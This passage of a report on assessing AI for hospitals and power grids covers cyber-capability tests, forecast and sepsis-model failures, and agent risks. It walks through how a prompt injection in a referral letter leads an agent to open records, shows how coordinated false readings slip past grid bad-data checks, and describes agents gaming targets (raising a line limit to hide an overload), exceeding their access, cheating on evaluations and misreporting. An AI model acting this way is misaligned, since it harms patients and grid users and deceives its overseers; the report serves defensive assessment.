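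This changed within weeks. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, but the result shows that the capability exists. The improvement came from an update to an existing model, not a new release.

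Cooling Tower is easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and the model started with access to it. Gaining that access may be the hardest part for an outside attacker, but an agent that the operator has connected already has it. AISI's starting position therefore resembles Cases A and B in this respect, although neither agent in those cases has been told to attack anything.

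Later results make weak defences a less likely explanation for the finding. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, described tests on a better-protected office network with no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

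This range did not include industrial equipment, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits: nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration mistake let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. The models would presumably do worse against an alert security team, but these runs don't show how much worse.

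The security contractor Booz Allen tested frontier AI models on real industrial controllers in an isolated network. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reported in October that the models achieved all eight attack objectives, though they had to wait for human approval before anything physical happened. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary means of communication. One model found that a single gateway had live connections to 14 control devices, which an operator would have missed if its assessment listed only the gateway.

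### What the Frenos study measured

The most widely reported figure on AI and infrastructure attacks also dates from October 2026. In tests by the security company Frenos, three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9% of attempts. Frenos gave ten models a total of 16,980 tests, which Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks down into 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

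That headline figure applies to only three of the ten models. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports results of 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% for three other frontier models, meaning the most advanced commercial ones. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best non-American one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so an operator can't look up the one it plans to connect. Still, the results vary so widely that a label such as "frontier model" is a poor substitute for testing the particular model.

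Frenos also made the task easier by telling the models about the target, their existing access, the available actions and the goal. The models had to arrange the actions in an order that would work in a simulation, and some left out necessary steps or assumed privileges they didn't have. So the study measured planning, and Frenos stressed that it had not shown that AI could find and attack a target without human direction.

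Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming results. It sells simulated attacks on industrial networks, according to CyberSecTools' *Frenos Simulated OT Pen Testing Platform*. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and its finding that some models plan well is consistent with the results from AISI, which has nothing to sell. But Frenos chose both the tasks and the definition of success, so an operator should probably give little weight to the exact percentages until someone independent repeats the work.

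### How prompts, tools and attempts change a score

A capability score depends on both the model and the test set-up, including how much computing the model is allowed to use. AISI usually limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task so that it can compare results over time. With this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's main suite on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. An assessor who had kept the limit might have concluded that the model could not do the sixth task.

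AISI compared different computing budgets on seven benchmarks and found that success rates rose by up to 25% with more computing, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Newer models gained the most, so a test with a budget that was generous for last year's model may miss much of what this year's model can do.

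Supporting software can matter just as much. For a separate ranking of models by threat, Booz Allen tested them without tools to measure what each could do alone. A cheap piece of software was enough to erase the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Tools don't always help much, though. In EPRI's multiple-choice test, web search added at most four points, and EPRI warns that it can bring in misleading material.

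More attempts raise the chance that a model succeeds at least once but lower the chance that it succeeds every time. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵) and about a 0.2% chance of succeeding all five times (0.3⁵). A 30% success rate would be far too low for drafting antibiotic orders, but it would be alarming for getting into the pharmacy system, because one success is enough to cause harm. Frenos reports both the number of attack paths that a model solved at least once and the share of attempts that succeeded.

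An assessor could choose the settings as follows.

| Setting | To measure the approved task | To measure unwanted capability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions that staff will actually use | The most effective instructions a specialist can write |
| Tools | The tools in the final product | Those tools, plus any others the agent could find or build with its access |
| Computing budget | The limit in normal use | A budget that rises until the results stop improving |
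| Attempts | The share of all runs that succeed | Whether any run succeeds |
| Safeguards | Switched on | Switched on, then switched off if the vendor allows it |

Someone also has to read what the system did during the test. *AISI's Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a review of 6,390 test records, found problems including refusals and faulty use of tools. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some cyber tasks, AISI got past the refusals by trying again. Cheating can also make scores too high, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some models may behave differently when they are being tested, which limits how much any score can prove.

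### Testing the product that will be connected

Few hospitals or grid companies could build anything like Cooling Tower, but they don't need to. They can ask the vendor which underlying model and version the product uses, then look up the published results for it. They should treat those results as a minimum estimate of what the product can do, since testers may have missed something and the vendor may have added tools. If the vendor won't name the model, it is safer to assume that it is as capable as the best one on the market.

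Open-weight models can have strong cyber capabilities too. AISI found in July 2026 that the leading ones were only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. EPRI suggests that utilities consider open-weight models for sensitive uses because the models can run on a utility's own computers. This keeps data in-house and prevents unannounced updates, but the utility loses the developer's monitoring and has to provide its own.

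The operator then tests the actual product in an isolated copy of its network, with invented data and the same kinds of login the product will have. In Case B, testers might tell the agent to open a child's record, calculate a dose, and send an order to the pharmacy without a doctor's signature. In Case A, they might ask the assistant to find any route from its read-only account to a system that can send commands to a power station.

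Success at any of these shows that the agent has both the capability and the access. A failure is harder to interpret. The login may have blocked the agent, and that protection will hold for as long as the login stays the same. Or the agent may have had access but lacked the skill to use it, and the next update could remove that only obstacle. The test records should show which happened, and an operator that can't tell should assume the agent lacked only the skill.

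## When do forecasting, alerting and diagnostic models fail?

Assessing a predictive model mostly means finding out when it gives wrong answers. This is difficult because wrong answers look like right ones. A demand forecast, for example, is a number of megawatts whether the day is normal or unlike any in the model's training data. But operators have used predictive models for much longer than language models, and the record of what goes wrong is better.

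### Weather outside the training data

A predictive model learns from past cases how its inputs relate to an outcome, such as how temperature relates to electricity demand. When new data differ from the training data, which statisticians call distribution shift, the model's prediction depends on how the developer built it. Suppose demand rises by 1 gigawatt for every degree below freezing, and the coldest day in the training data was −10°C. Many models use decision trees, which group a new case with similar past cases and predict a value based on that group. At −18°C, such a model would forecast about the same demand as at −10°C, which is 8 gigawatts too low. A model that extends a straight line would forecast this example correctly, but its forecast would be too low if demand rose faster in extreme cold, for instance if heat pumps switched to less efficient backup heaters.

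Forecasts had this problem during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. PJM runs the grid for all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* reports that temperatures there fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours on 23 December, and that PJM had forecast demand of almost 127 gigawatts. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) puts the actual peak at 136 gigawatts. A forecast for the next morning, made about 26 hours ahead, was worse. It was 8.62% too low, or more than 10 gigawatts, according to Sotkiewicz's presentation on PJM's performance.

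These days were unusual not only for their extreme cold but also because they fell on the Christmas weekend and because demand climbed throughout 23 December, as it does in summer, and barely fell overnight. A model may have learned from many cold days and many holidays but very few cold holidays, so an assessor should look for rare combinations as well as extreme values. PJM had a bigger problem than the forecast, because about 47 gigawatts of generation was unavailable on the morning of 24 December. But a forecast error of 10 gigawatts matters most when there is little spare generation to cover it.

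A demand forecast can also fail because the weather forecast it uses was wrong. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists both demand modelling and lower-than-forecast temperatures as problems for a cold spell in December 2025. An operator can separate the two by rerunning the model with the actual temperatures. If most of the error remains, the model is the main cause.

In January 2026, PJM expected demand to exceed its winter record of 147 gigawatts, but demand stayed under 140, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Winter Storm Fern* (2026). PJM suggested that the weather had been milder than forecast and that building closures had reduced demand. Yet Smith and Kimmel's *System Operations Report* (2026) gives an average hourly error of only 1.73% for that month. The two figures may come from forecasts made at different times, but an average over 744 hours can easily hide a few bad days.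 Silverstein, a critic of such averages quoted by S&P Global, argues that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". An assessor should ask for the largest errors and their direction, because a forecast that is too high wastes money on standby generation, while one that is too low can leave the grid short of power.

### Changes that last

Some lasting changes make a model steadily less accurate, which is known as drift. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) calls this "model degradation" and gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when weekday peak demand in PJM's region fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020. Offices had closed, so demand was lower than before at the same temperature, even in ordinary weather.

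Checking that the inputs are within their normal range would not reveal this kind of drift. The operator has to compare forecasts with outcomes. This is fairly easy on a grid because actual demand is known soon afterwards, but a hospital may wait days for a firm diagnosis.

Drift can also be so gradual that nobody notices when it becomes serious. Walter and colleagues point out that deciding when to retrain a model or switch to a backup is difficult, and that alarms help only if staff have time to respond. PJM abandoned a model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids, even though it had tested well, because nobody was available to maintain it. Before connecting a model, an operator should therefore decide who will maintain it.

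### What the Epic Sepsis Model learned to predict

A model can also fail because its developer trained it on a proxy, a substitute for the outcome that users care about. Developers use proxies because the real outcome is often hard to measure. For example, no single test shows when sepsis begins, so a developer might instead use the time when a doctor ordered antibiotics, which hospitals record.

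The best-documented failure is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the company that supplies health records to more than half of US hospitals. Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset by clinicians' actions, such as ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although its purpose was to help them recognise it sooner. It also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

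*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested this version on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, excluding scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of all stays). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group it could have helped most.

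The study also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its onset. A hospital comparing the two results has to decide which definition matches what it wants the model to do.

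Results varied widely in later studies of the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies to get an AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation to real differences between sites or studies rather than chance, so the average would have been a poor guide to how the model would perform at an individual hospital.

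### A better model with uneven results

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), it learns from each hospital's own data and uses Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

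| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| All patients who had sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

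The second version beat the first in all four systems, where the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version also seems to rely less on what doctors already know. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of these orders.

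The new target is still partly a proxy. The study counted an infection as suspected only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a miss. Alerts may also have prompted some of the orders used to classify patients as having sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change significantly after the model was introduced. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

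Hospitals also need to know which version they have. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Missing and out-of-date inputs

The second version of Epic's sepsis model can't produce reliable scores in the first hour of care without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before the result was available. At Michigan, this excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 69.9%, it catches 42% of all sepsis cases (0.6 × 0.699). Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors didn't need an alert, but a hospital that expected the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would overestimate how many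 it catches.

In some models, a missing input may be hard to spot because software often fills the gap with a typical value. A patient whose blood result is late can then look healthier than she is. A missing test can also be informative, because doctors tend to order certain tests only when they are worried. If a hospital starts giving one of these tests to everyone, a model that learned from the old pattern may become less accurate.

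Out-of-date inputs were a serious problem for PJM during Winter Storm Elliott. PJM relied on data from power station owners about which generators were available, but the data often did not match what the generators could do, and PJM discovered this only when it expected them to start. About 6 gigawatts of generation that PJM had called on was not running in time for the morning peak on 24 December.

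The control-room assistant in Case A would be vulnerable to the same problem. It might correctly calculate that station Y should produce another 50 megawatts, but from a record that still lists Y as available after its fuel line has frozen. The company can test for this by deleting each input in turn, delaying it, or holding it at an old value. When an essential input is missing or too old, the assistant should withhold its recommendation and show the dispatcher the reason.

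### Falsified readings that pass the grid's checks

Walter and colleagues warn of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In a false-data attack, the attacker changes the live readings that reach the model after training.

Grids have some protection against false readings because measurements must be consistent with one another. In Case A, suppose the line carrying 430 megawatts ends at a substation that sends 250 megawatts to one town and 180 to another. If an attacker changes the line's reading to 390, the energy management system can detect the error because 250 and 180 do not add up to 390. But if the attacker also changes the first town's reading to 210, the readings add up again. The line then appears to be safely below its 400-megawatt limit, so the assistant recommends nothing while the line overheats.

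In a real network, more measurements depend on these flows, and the attacker has to change all of them consistently. A simplified model shows why this can work. The readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state of the grid, H describes how that state determines the readings, and e is measurement error. The energy management system finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then checks the remainder, z − Hx̂. A large remainder indicates bad data.

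If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any false change in the state of the grid, the best estimate becomes x̂ + c. The unexplained part becomes z + Hc − H(x̂ + c), which equals z − Hx̂, the same as before the attack, so the check doesn't detect it. Real power flows don't follow these linear equations exactly, which makes a perfect attack harder. The attacker also needs a good model of the network and control over enough of the readings.

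The company can use this last requirement by securing the measurements an attacker would need. In the example, if nobody can tamper with either town's meter, the attacker can't hide the overload. An AI model that looks for unusual readings is a weaker defence, because 390 megawatts is an ordinary flow. Assessors should test groups of false readings as well as single ones, in an isolated copy of the network.

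Hospitals have fewer automatic checks of this kind because no physical law determines a patient's blood count from her temperature. In Case B, a nurse or doctor who examines the patient may be the best protection against a false reading.

### What to compare before trusting a result from elsewhere

All four health systems in the 2026 study had tuned Epic's model to their own patients, but its performance still varied. An alert threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. A local check should therefore compare the new site with the original one in at least four respects.

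Most obviously, these models can fail when the population changes. Suppose a model catches 60% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 12% of the others. If 6.4% of patients have sepsis, about 25% of those it flags will have the condition. If only 1.8% have it, the figure falls to about 8%, even though the model is just as accurate for patients with sepsis and for those without it. The type of case matters too. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that their model is better at detecting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital. Case B's agent works on the wards, so results that include many emergency patients could overstate how well it will perform there.

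The same number can mean different things depending on the equipment that produced it. One laboratory may report lactate, a chemical that often rises in sepsis, in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), while another uses milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A result of 2 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, so a model that read the 18 as mmol/L would make a healthy patient look critically ill. A grid company should check how accurate its sensors are and how often they send readings.

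Hospitals differ in coding practice, which is how staff record what happens. They bill for sepsis differently, for example, so a difference in measured accuracy may come from the records instead of the model. To check, the hospital can have doctors review a sample of cases without seeing the model's scores. Grid companies' records also differ. Walter and colleagues describe a model that read maintenance requests to predict when new equipment would go live. Requests from different companies needed different preparation, and PJM decided to keep relying on human judgement.

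Assessors also have to check when each input became available, which is easy to get wrong in a test on old data. A database may list a blood result under the time the nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory finished the analysis an hour later. A test that uses the earlier time gives the model information it would not have had on the ward. To avoid this, the hospital should replay each record in the order the information arrived.

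### When many operators use AI

Even a model that passes all these local checks can contribute to a failure if many operators use it. Suppose ten grid companies each forecast demand with a typical error of 200 megawatts. If their errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the typical combined error will be about 630 megawatts (200 × √10). If all ten use the same model and it misjudges a cold front that affects them all, the errors could add up to 2,000 megawatts.

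Operators' decisions may also interact badly. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simplified simulation of a grid in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Some operators choose how much power to generate, and others choose how much to take for their customers. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, and a mismatch between supply and consumption reduces everyone's payoff. In each round, the program randomly selects one operator to change its choice, unless a simulated communication fault has cut that operator off. Operators usually choose a good option but occasionally a bad one.

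In the main experiment, operators with AI could consider every available option, while those without it could consider only small changes. The researchers gave AI to between one and twelve operators of each type. They ran each version 50 times, with 1,000 rounds per run, and measured the combined welfare of all operators.

With only a few AI users, welfare rose steadily towards the best level. With more of them, it reached that level faster, but a growing number of runs then fell to a much worse level and tended to stay there. The researchers think this happened because an operator with AI could make one very large mistake that others could not fully correct. Operators without AI made only small mistakes. The researchers saw no similar fall when they tested AI that made decisions faster, had more reliable communications or was more likely to choose the best option.

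The experiment is weak evidence about real grids. It contains no AI system, since "AI" means only a longer list of options. Welfare collapsed even when the researchers recreated the original version of the game, in which every operator had the full list. The danger therefore seems to come from large, uncoordinated changes, whoever makes them. The simulation also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading outages, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model on which they based it. Nor does it model operators' understanding. It only limits operators without AI to smaller steps, although RAND's summary suggests that they struggled to understand the others' moves.

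The study does suggest a useful test for Case A. Suppose a neighbouring company has a similar assistant, and both assistants see the same line carrying 430 megawatts. Each recommends shifting 50 megawatts, which would lower the flow by 30. If dispatchers at both companies make the change, the flow falls to 370 megawatts, and twice as much power as either assistant expected moves onto other lines. One of those lines could then overload, even though each recommendation was safe by itself. The company could look for this problem by running two copies of the assistant in its simulator, each advising on different power stations.

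## How can a language model or agent be misled or exceed its instructions?

A language model can fail in ways a predictive model can't. It may present invented information as fact (fabrication), follow an instruction an outsider has hidden in something it reads (prompt injection), or take a step nobody asked for to help finish the task (unrequested action). In Case B, any of these could put the same wrong antibiotic order on a doctor's screen, but they have different causes and need different tests. For example, comparing every blood result in a draft with the laboratory system would expose an invented result but would not stop the agent from obeying a forged instruction to open a child's record.

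### Invented facts

Language models produce text that plausibly follows from what came before, so when a fact is missing, they may fill the gap with something that merely sounds right. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six government agencies from five countries and published in May 2026, attributes this partly to training. Developers typically train models to produce answers that people rate highly, which doesn't teach them to detect gaps in their knowledge.

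Agents can also invent facts about a particular patient. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* reports that an agent system called OpenManus produced 728 fabrications in tests on 214 simulated medical cases. These were either statements the patient had never made or measurements nobody had taken. A second language model checked the output and blocked 532 of them (73%), but the other 196 affected the diagnosis in 149 of the 214 cases (70%). A modified version of the system produced 461 fabrications. The checking model blocked 80% of these, and the rest affected 36% of diagnoses.

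OpenManus produced an average of 3.4 fabrications per case, so a filter that catches most of them can still leave most patients exposed to at least one. An assessor should count the patients affected as well as the errors the filter blocks.

### False statements in the record

A false statement in the input can also mislead a model. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this with 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. They asked each question in its original form, then again with one added sentence that falsely supported a wrong answer. They tested 11 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% with the added sentence. The models changed 51.5% of their initially correct answers, usually to the one the false sentence supported.

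False sentences were most effective when attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, and these overturned 69.5% of correct answers. Invented exceptions to medical rules overturned 64.1%. The agent in Case B would read this kind of text all day, and some of it could be false by accident, for example if a doctor at another hospital copied the wrong allergy into a discharge note.

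A high score on the original questions offered little protection against false information, and a hospital that chose between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on that score would have picked the one that was easier to mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with high reasoning effort, answered 83.5% of the questions correctly but abandoned 65.0% of those answers when it saw a false sentence. GPT-5.4, with medium effort, answered 81.3% correctly and abandoned 36.1% of those answers.

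In another version of the test, the models saw a true sentence supporting the right answer and false sentences supporting all the wrong ones. The models abandoned 18.7% of their correct answers, but average accuracy barely changed, at 70.5%, because the true sentence helped them correct about as many wrong answers. A hospital running a similar test should therefore compare answers case by case.

The results may somewhat overstate the problem. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the questions judged the original answer still correct in only 84.3% of reviews, so some of the models' changed answers may have been reasonable. A real patient's record may also contain evidence that contradicts a false statement.

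The hospital in Case B can get a more relevant figure by adding a false allergy or an outdated threshold to copies of past records and seeing whether the agent's drafts change. It can run a similar test with guidelines. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a method that uses 500 invented hospital cases. For each case, the model receives a genuine extract from a clinical guideline and an altered copy, and must choose the more trustworthy one.

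### Which errors remain when an agent can use a simulator?

Grid companies have an advantage over hospitals because software can calculate whether many claims about power flows are true. Language models do badly without such software. In *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) put 200 questions about power systems to ten models that had no tools. The models answered 39% correctly on average. Several were small, which lowers the average, but even the best, GPT-5.4, scored 73.5% overall and 62.5% on questions about whether a grid was breaking its operating limits.

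The models correctly handled only 41% of the questions that lacked enough information for an answer, compared with 78% of similar questions that had enough. The researchers had not told the models that they could decline to answer, so clearer instructions might help. These results are another reason to test the assistant in Case A with essential readings missing.

Models answer questions about a power network much more accurately when they can use a simulator. *VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) gave seven models 150 multiple-choice questions about a small local power network. The models scored 41 to 49% without tools and 97 to 100% when they could run power-flow software. With the software, they made eight mistakes in 1,050 answers. In seven of these, the software worked properly but the model drew the wrong answer from its results. In the eighth, the model didn't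 run the software.

However, these questions specified what to calculate. The assistant in Case A also has to decide what to check, and it could give false reassurance by correctly simulating the wrong events. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents make this decision on eight versions of a standard test grid. Each agent had to find the 20 most severe of 1,035 possible double outages, in which two lines or transformers fail together, but could run exact checks on only 80.

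GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst outages on average. A simple program that prioritized the most heavily loaded equipment found 52%, and random selection found 8%. Some other language models failed in more basic ways. One checked an average of only 28 of the 80 outages it was allowed to check. Another found some severe outages but submitted its report in only one of eight runs.

Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for an unsupported claim that an unsafe case is safe. The category is useful for Case A because a dispatcher who receives no warning has little reason to look further. But a company that copies the test should change the scoring. The study's false-safe rate counts dangerous outages that are missing from the agent's report. Each grid had 52 dangerous outages and the report had room for only 20, so even a perfect agent would have left out 32 of them, or 62%.

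The study was small, and its simplified calculations ignored voltage. Conventional software could check all 1,035 outages on a grid of this size, so there would be little reason to let an agent choose 80 to simulate. On a larger grid, where checking every combination may take too long, the company should record which outages the agent simulated and compare them with those a conventional screening program selects.

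### How a hidden instruction becomes an action

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Developers train models to give priority to the operator, but the model still has to judge which sentences are instructions and which are merely information. In Case B, an instruction could travel from a referral letter to another system as follows:

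1. Someone outside the hospital includes an instruction to the agent in a referral letter, in a part that staff are unlikely to read.
2. A clerk files the letter in the patient's record.
3. The agent reads the record to look for signs of sepsis, and the language model receives the letter along with the patient's results and notes.
4. The model mistakes the instruction for part of its task and makes a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something. It might ask for another patient's notes or draft an order for an unsuitable drug.
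5. The record system checks the agent's login, finds that the login permits the request, and carries it out.

The log shows an authorised agent making an authorised request, and nobody has stolen a password. The doctor might notice the unsuitable drug before signing the order. But the agent can open another patient's record without anyone's signature, so it may already have copied private information into the draft by the time the doctor sees it.

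In Case A, a contractor's maintenance ticket could contain an instruction to leave a certain power line out of the assistant's checks. The assistant would then run the simulation software without that line, and the software would report no overload on the remaining lines. The assistant can't send commands to a power station, but a dispatcher might enter its recommendation and overload the omitted line.

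In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, and added instructions to the patient's message before it reached the model. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without the added instructions. In 75 of the 108 conversations with added instructions, the unsafe advice persisted when the patient asked a follow-up question.

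The researchers also ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the leading models of the time. The models recommended thalidomide, a drug that can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attempts with the injection and in none without it.

Malicious referral letters may succeed less often than the 94% rate in these results, because the injected text was part of the user's own message and a model may be more suspicious of instructions in a letter. Newer models may also resist better. The models in the study had no tools, so the results can't show how often an injection would lead an agent to open a record or draft an order.

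Even a success rate of 1% would be worrying, because an attacker who sent 200 letters would have about an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. The hospital should therefore list everyone who can write text the agent reads, including patients and other hospitals. It can then use an isolated copy of its network to plant harmless instructions in each type of document and count both the tool calls the agent attempts and those that succeed.

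### Steps that nobody asked for

An agent can also overstep without outside interference. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that has to keep a computer system running as much as possible and might switch off security updates because they require restarts. This is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the stated target in a way that defeats the target's purpose.

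The assistant in Case A might do something similar when it can't find a safe way to relieve the line carrying 430 megawatts. If it can edit the inputs to the simulation, it could raise the line's limit from 400 megawatts to 440 and report that the overload is gone. In Case B, a hospital might judge the agent by how quickly patients with sepsis receive antibiotics. The agent could improve that figure by drafting antibiotic orders for every doubtful case, including for many patients who don't need them.

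AI systems have also taken unrequested actions outside invented examples. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which is evidence that the problem can reach real health-related systems. In September, AISI reported that AI had acted out of scope in a simulation, which let AISI study the problem without putting anyone's systems at risk.

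A hospital or utility can't use either case to estimate how often its own agent would exceed its instructions, because that depends on the model, the task and the tools. An agent that can reach files also won't necessarily change a prescription or open a breaker.

A good way to test for unrequested action is to give the agent a task that it can't complete within its limits. In Case A, the company could create an overload that no permitted shift in generation would relieve. The assistant should report that it has found no solution. It fails the test if it changes a limit, looks for another account or claims success, even if the result looks good on screen.

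Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and may misreport what they did, so the company should compare the assistant's account with logs the assistant can't edit, and make the test resemble ordinary work as closely as possible.

### The five categories in the joint guidance

The May 2026 guidance from agencies including CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand divides the risks of agents into five categories. The table applies these categories to the two invented cases.

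| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone else uses its identity | In Case B, the agent's login opens children's records |
| Design and configuration | The operator sets up the agent insecurely, for instance by checking permissions only when it starts | In Case B, the hospital withdraws access to a ward, but the agent keeps using that morning's permission |
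| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or obeys an attacker | In Case A, the assistant raises a line's limit to make an overload disappear |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | In Case A, another agent supplies an invented demand figure, and the assistant bases its recommendation on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action or who is responsible | In Case B, the logs don't show why the agent drafted a harmful order |

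One incident can involve several categories of risk. The guidance describes a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then exploits the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Other agents trust the purchasing agent, and the logs look normal because the purchasing agent has permission for everything it does. The excessive access is a privilege risk, the trust between agents is a structural risk, and the misleading logs are an accountability risk.

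The categories help in finding hazards but are less useful for dividing up the work. Prompt injection and specification gaming come under behaviour, but the guidance discusses fabrication mainly under accountability. If the hospital gave behaviour to its testing team and accountability to its lawyers, perhaps nobody would check for fabricated blood results. The agencies also recommend STPA, the method of looking for unsafe commands, which avoids this problem because it starts from the harm.

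### Should operators keep agents to low-risk tasks?

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". On a strict reading, this rules out both invented cases, because patient records are sensitive even if the agent only reads them, and advice about an overloaded transmission line is not low-risk.

Other parts of the guidance are less strict. The agencies say that people should approve high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never did high-impact work. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and increasing access and autonomy in stages. They say caution is needed partly because current security practices, evaluation methods and standards are immature. The advice therefore makes most sense as a starting point that operators can move beyond as they collect evidence.

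The main objection is that delay can also be dangerous, as it is for the sepsis patients in Case B who are treated late. During a storm, dispatchers may face several overloads at once. If operators limit agents to routine paperwork, agents can't help in the situations where faster work would prevent the most harm.

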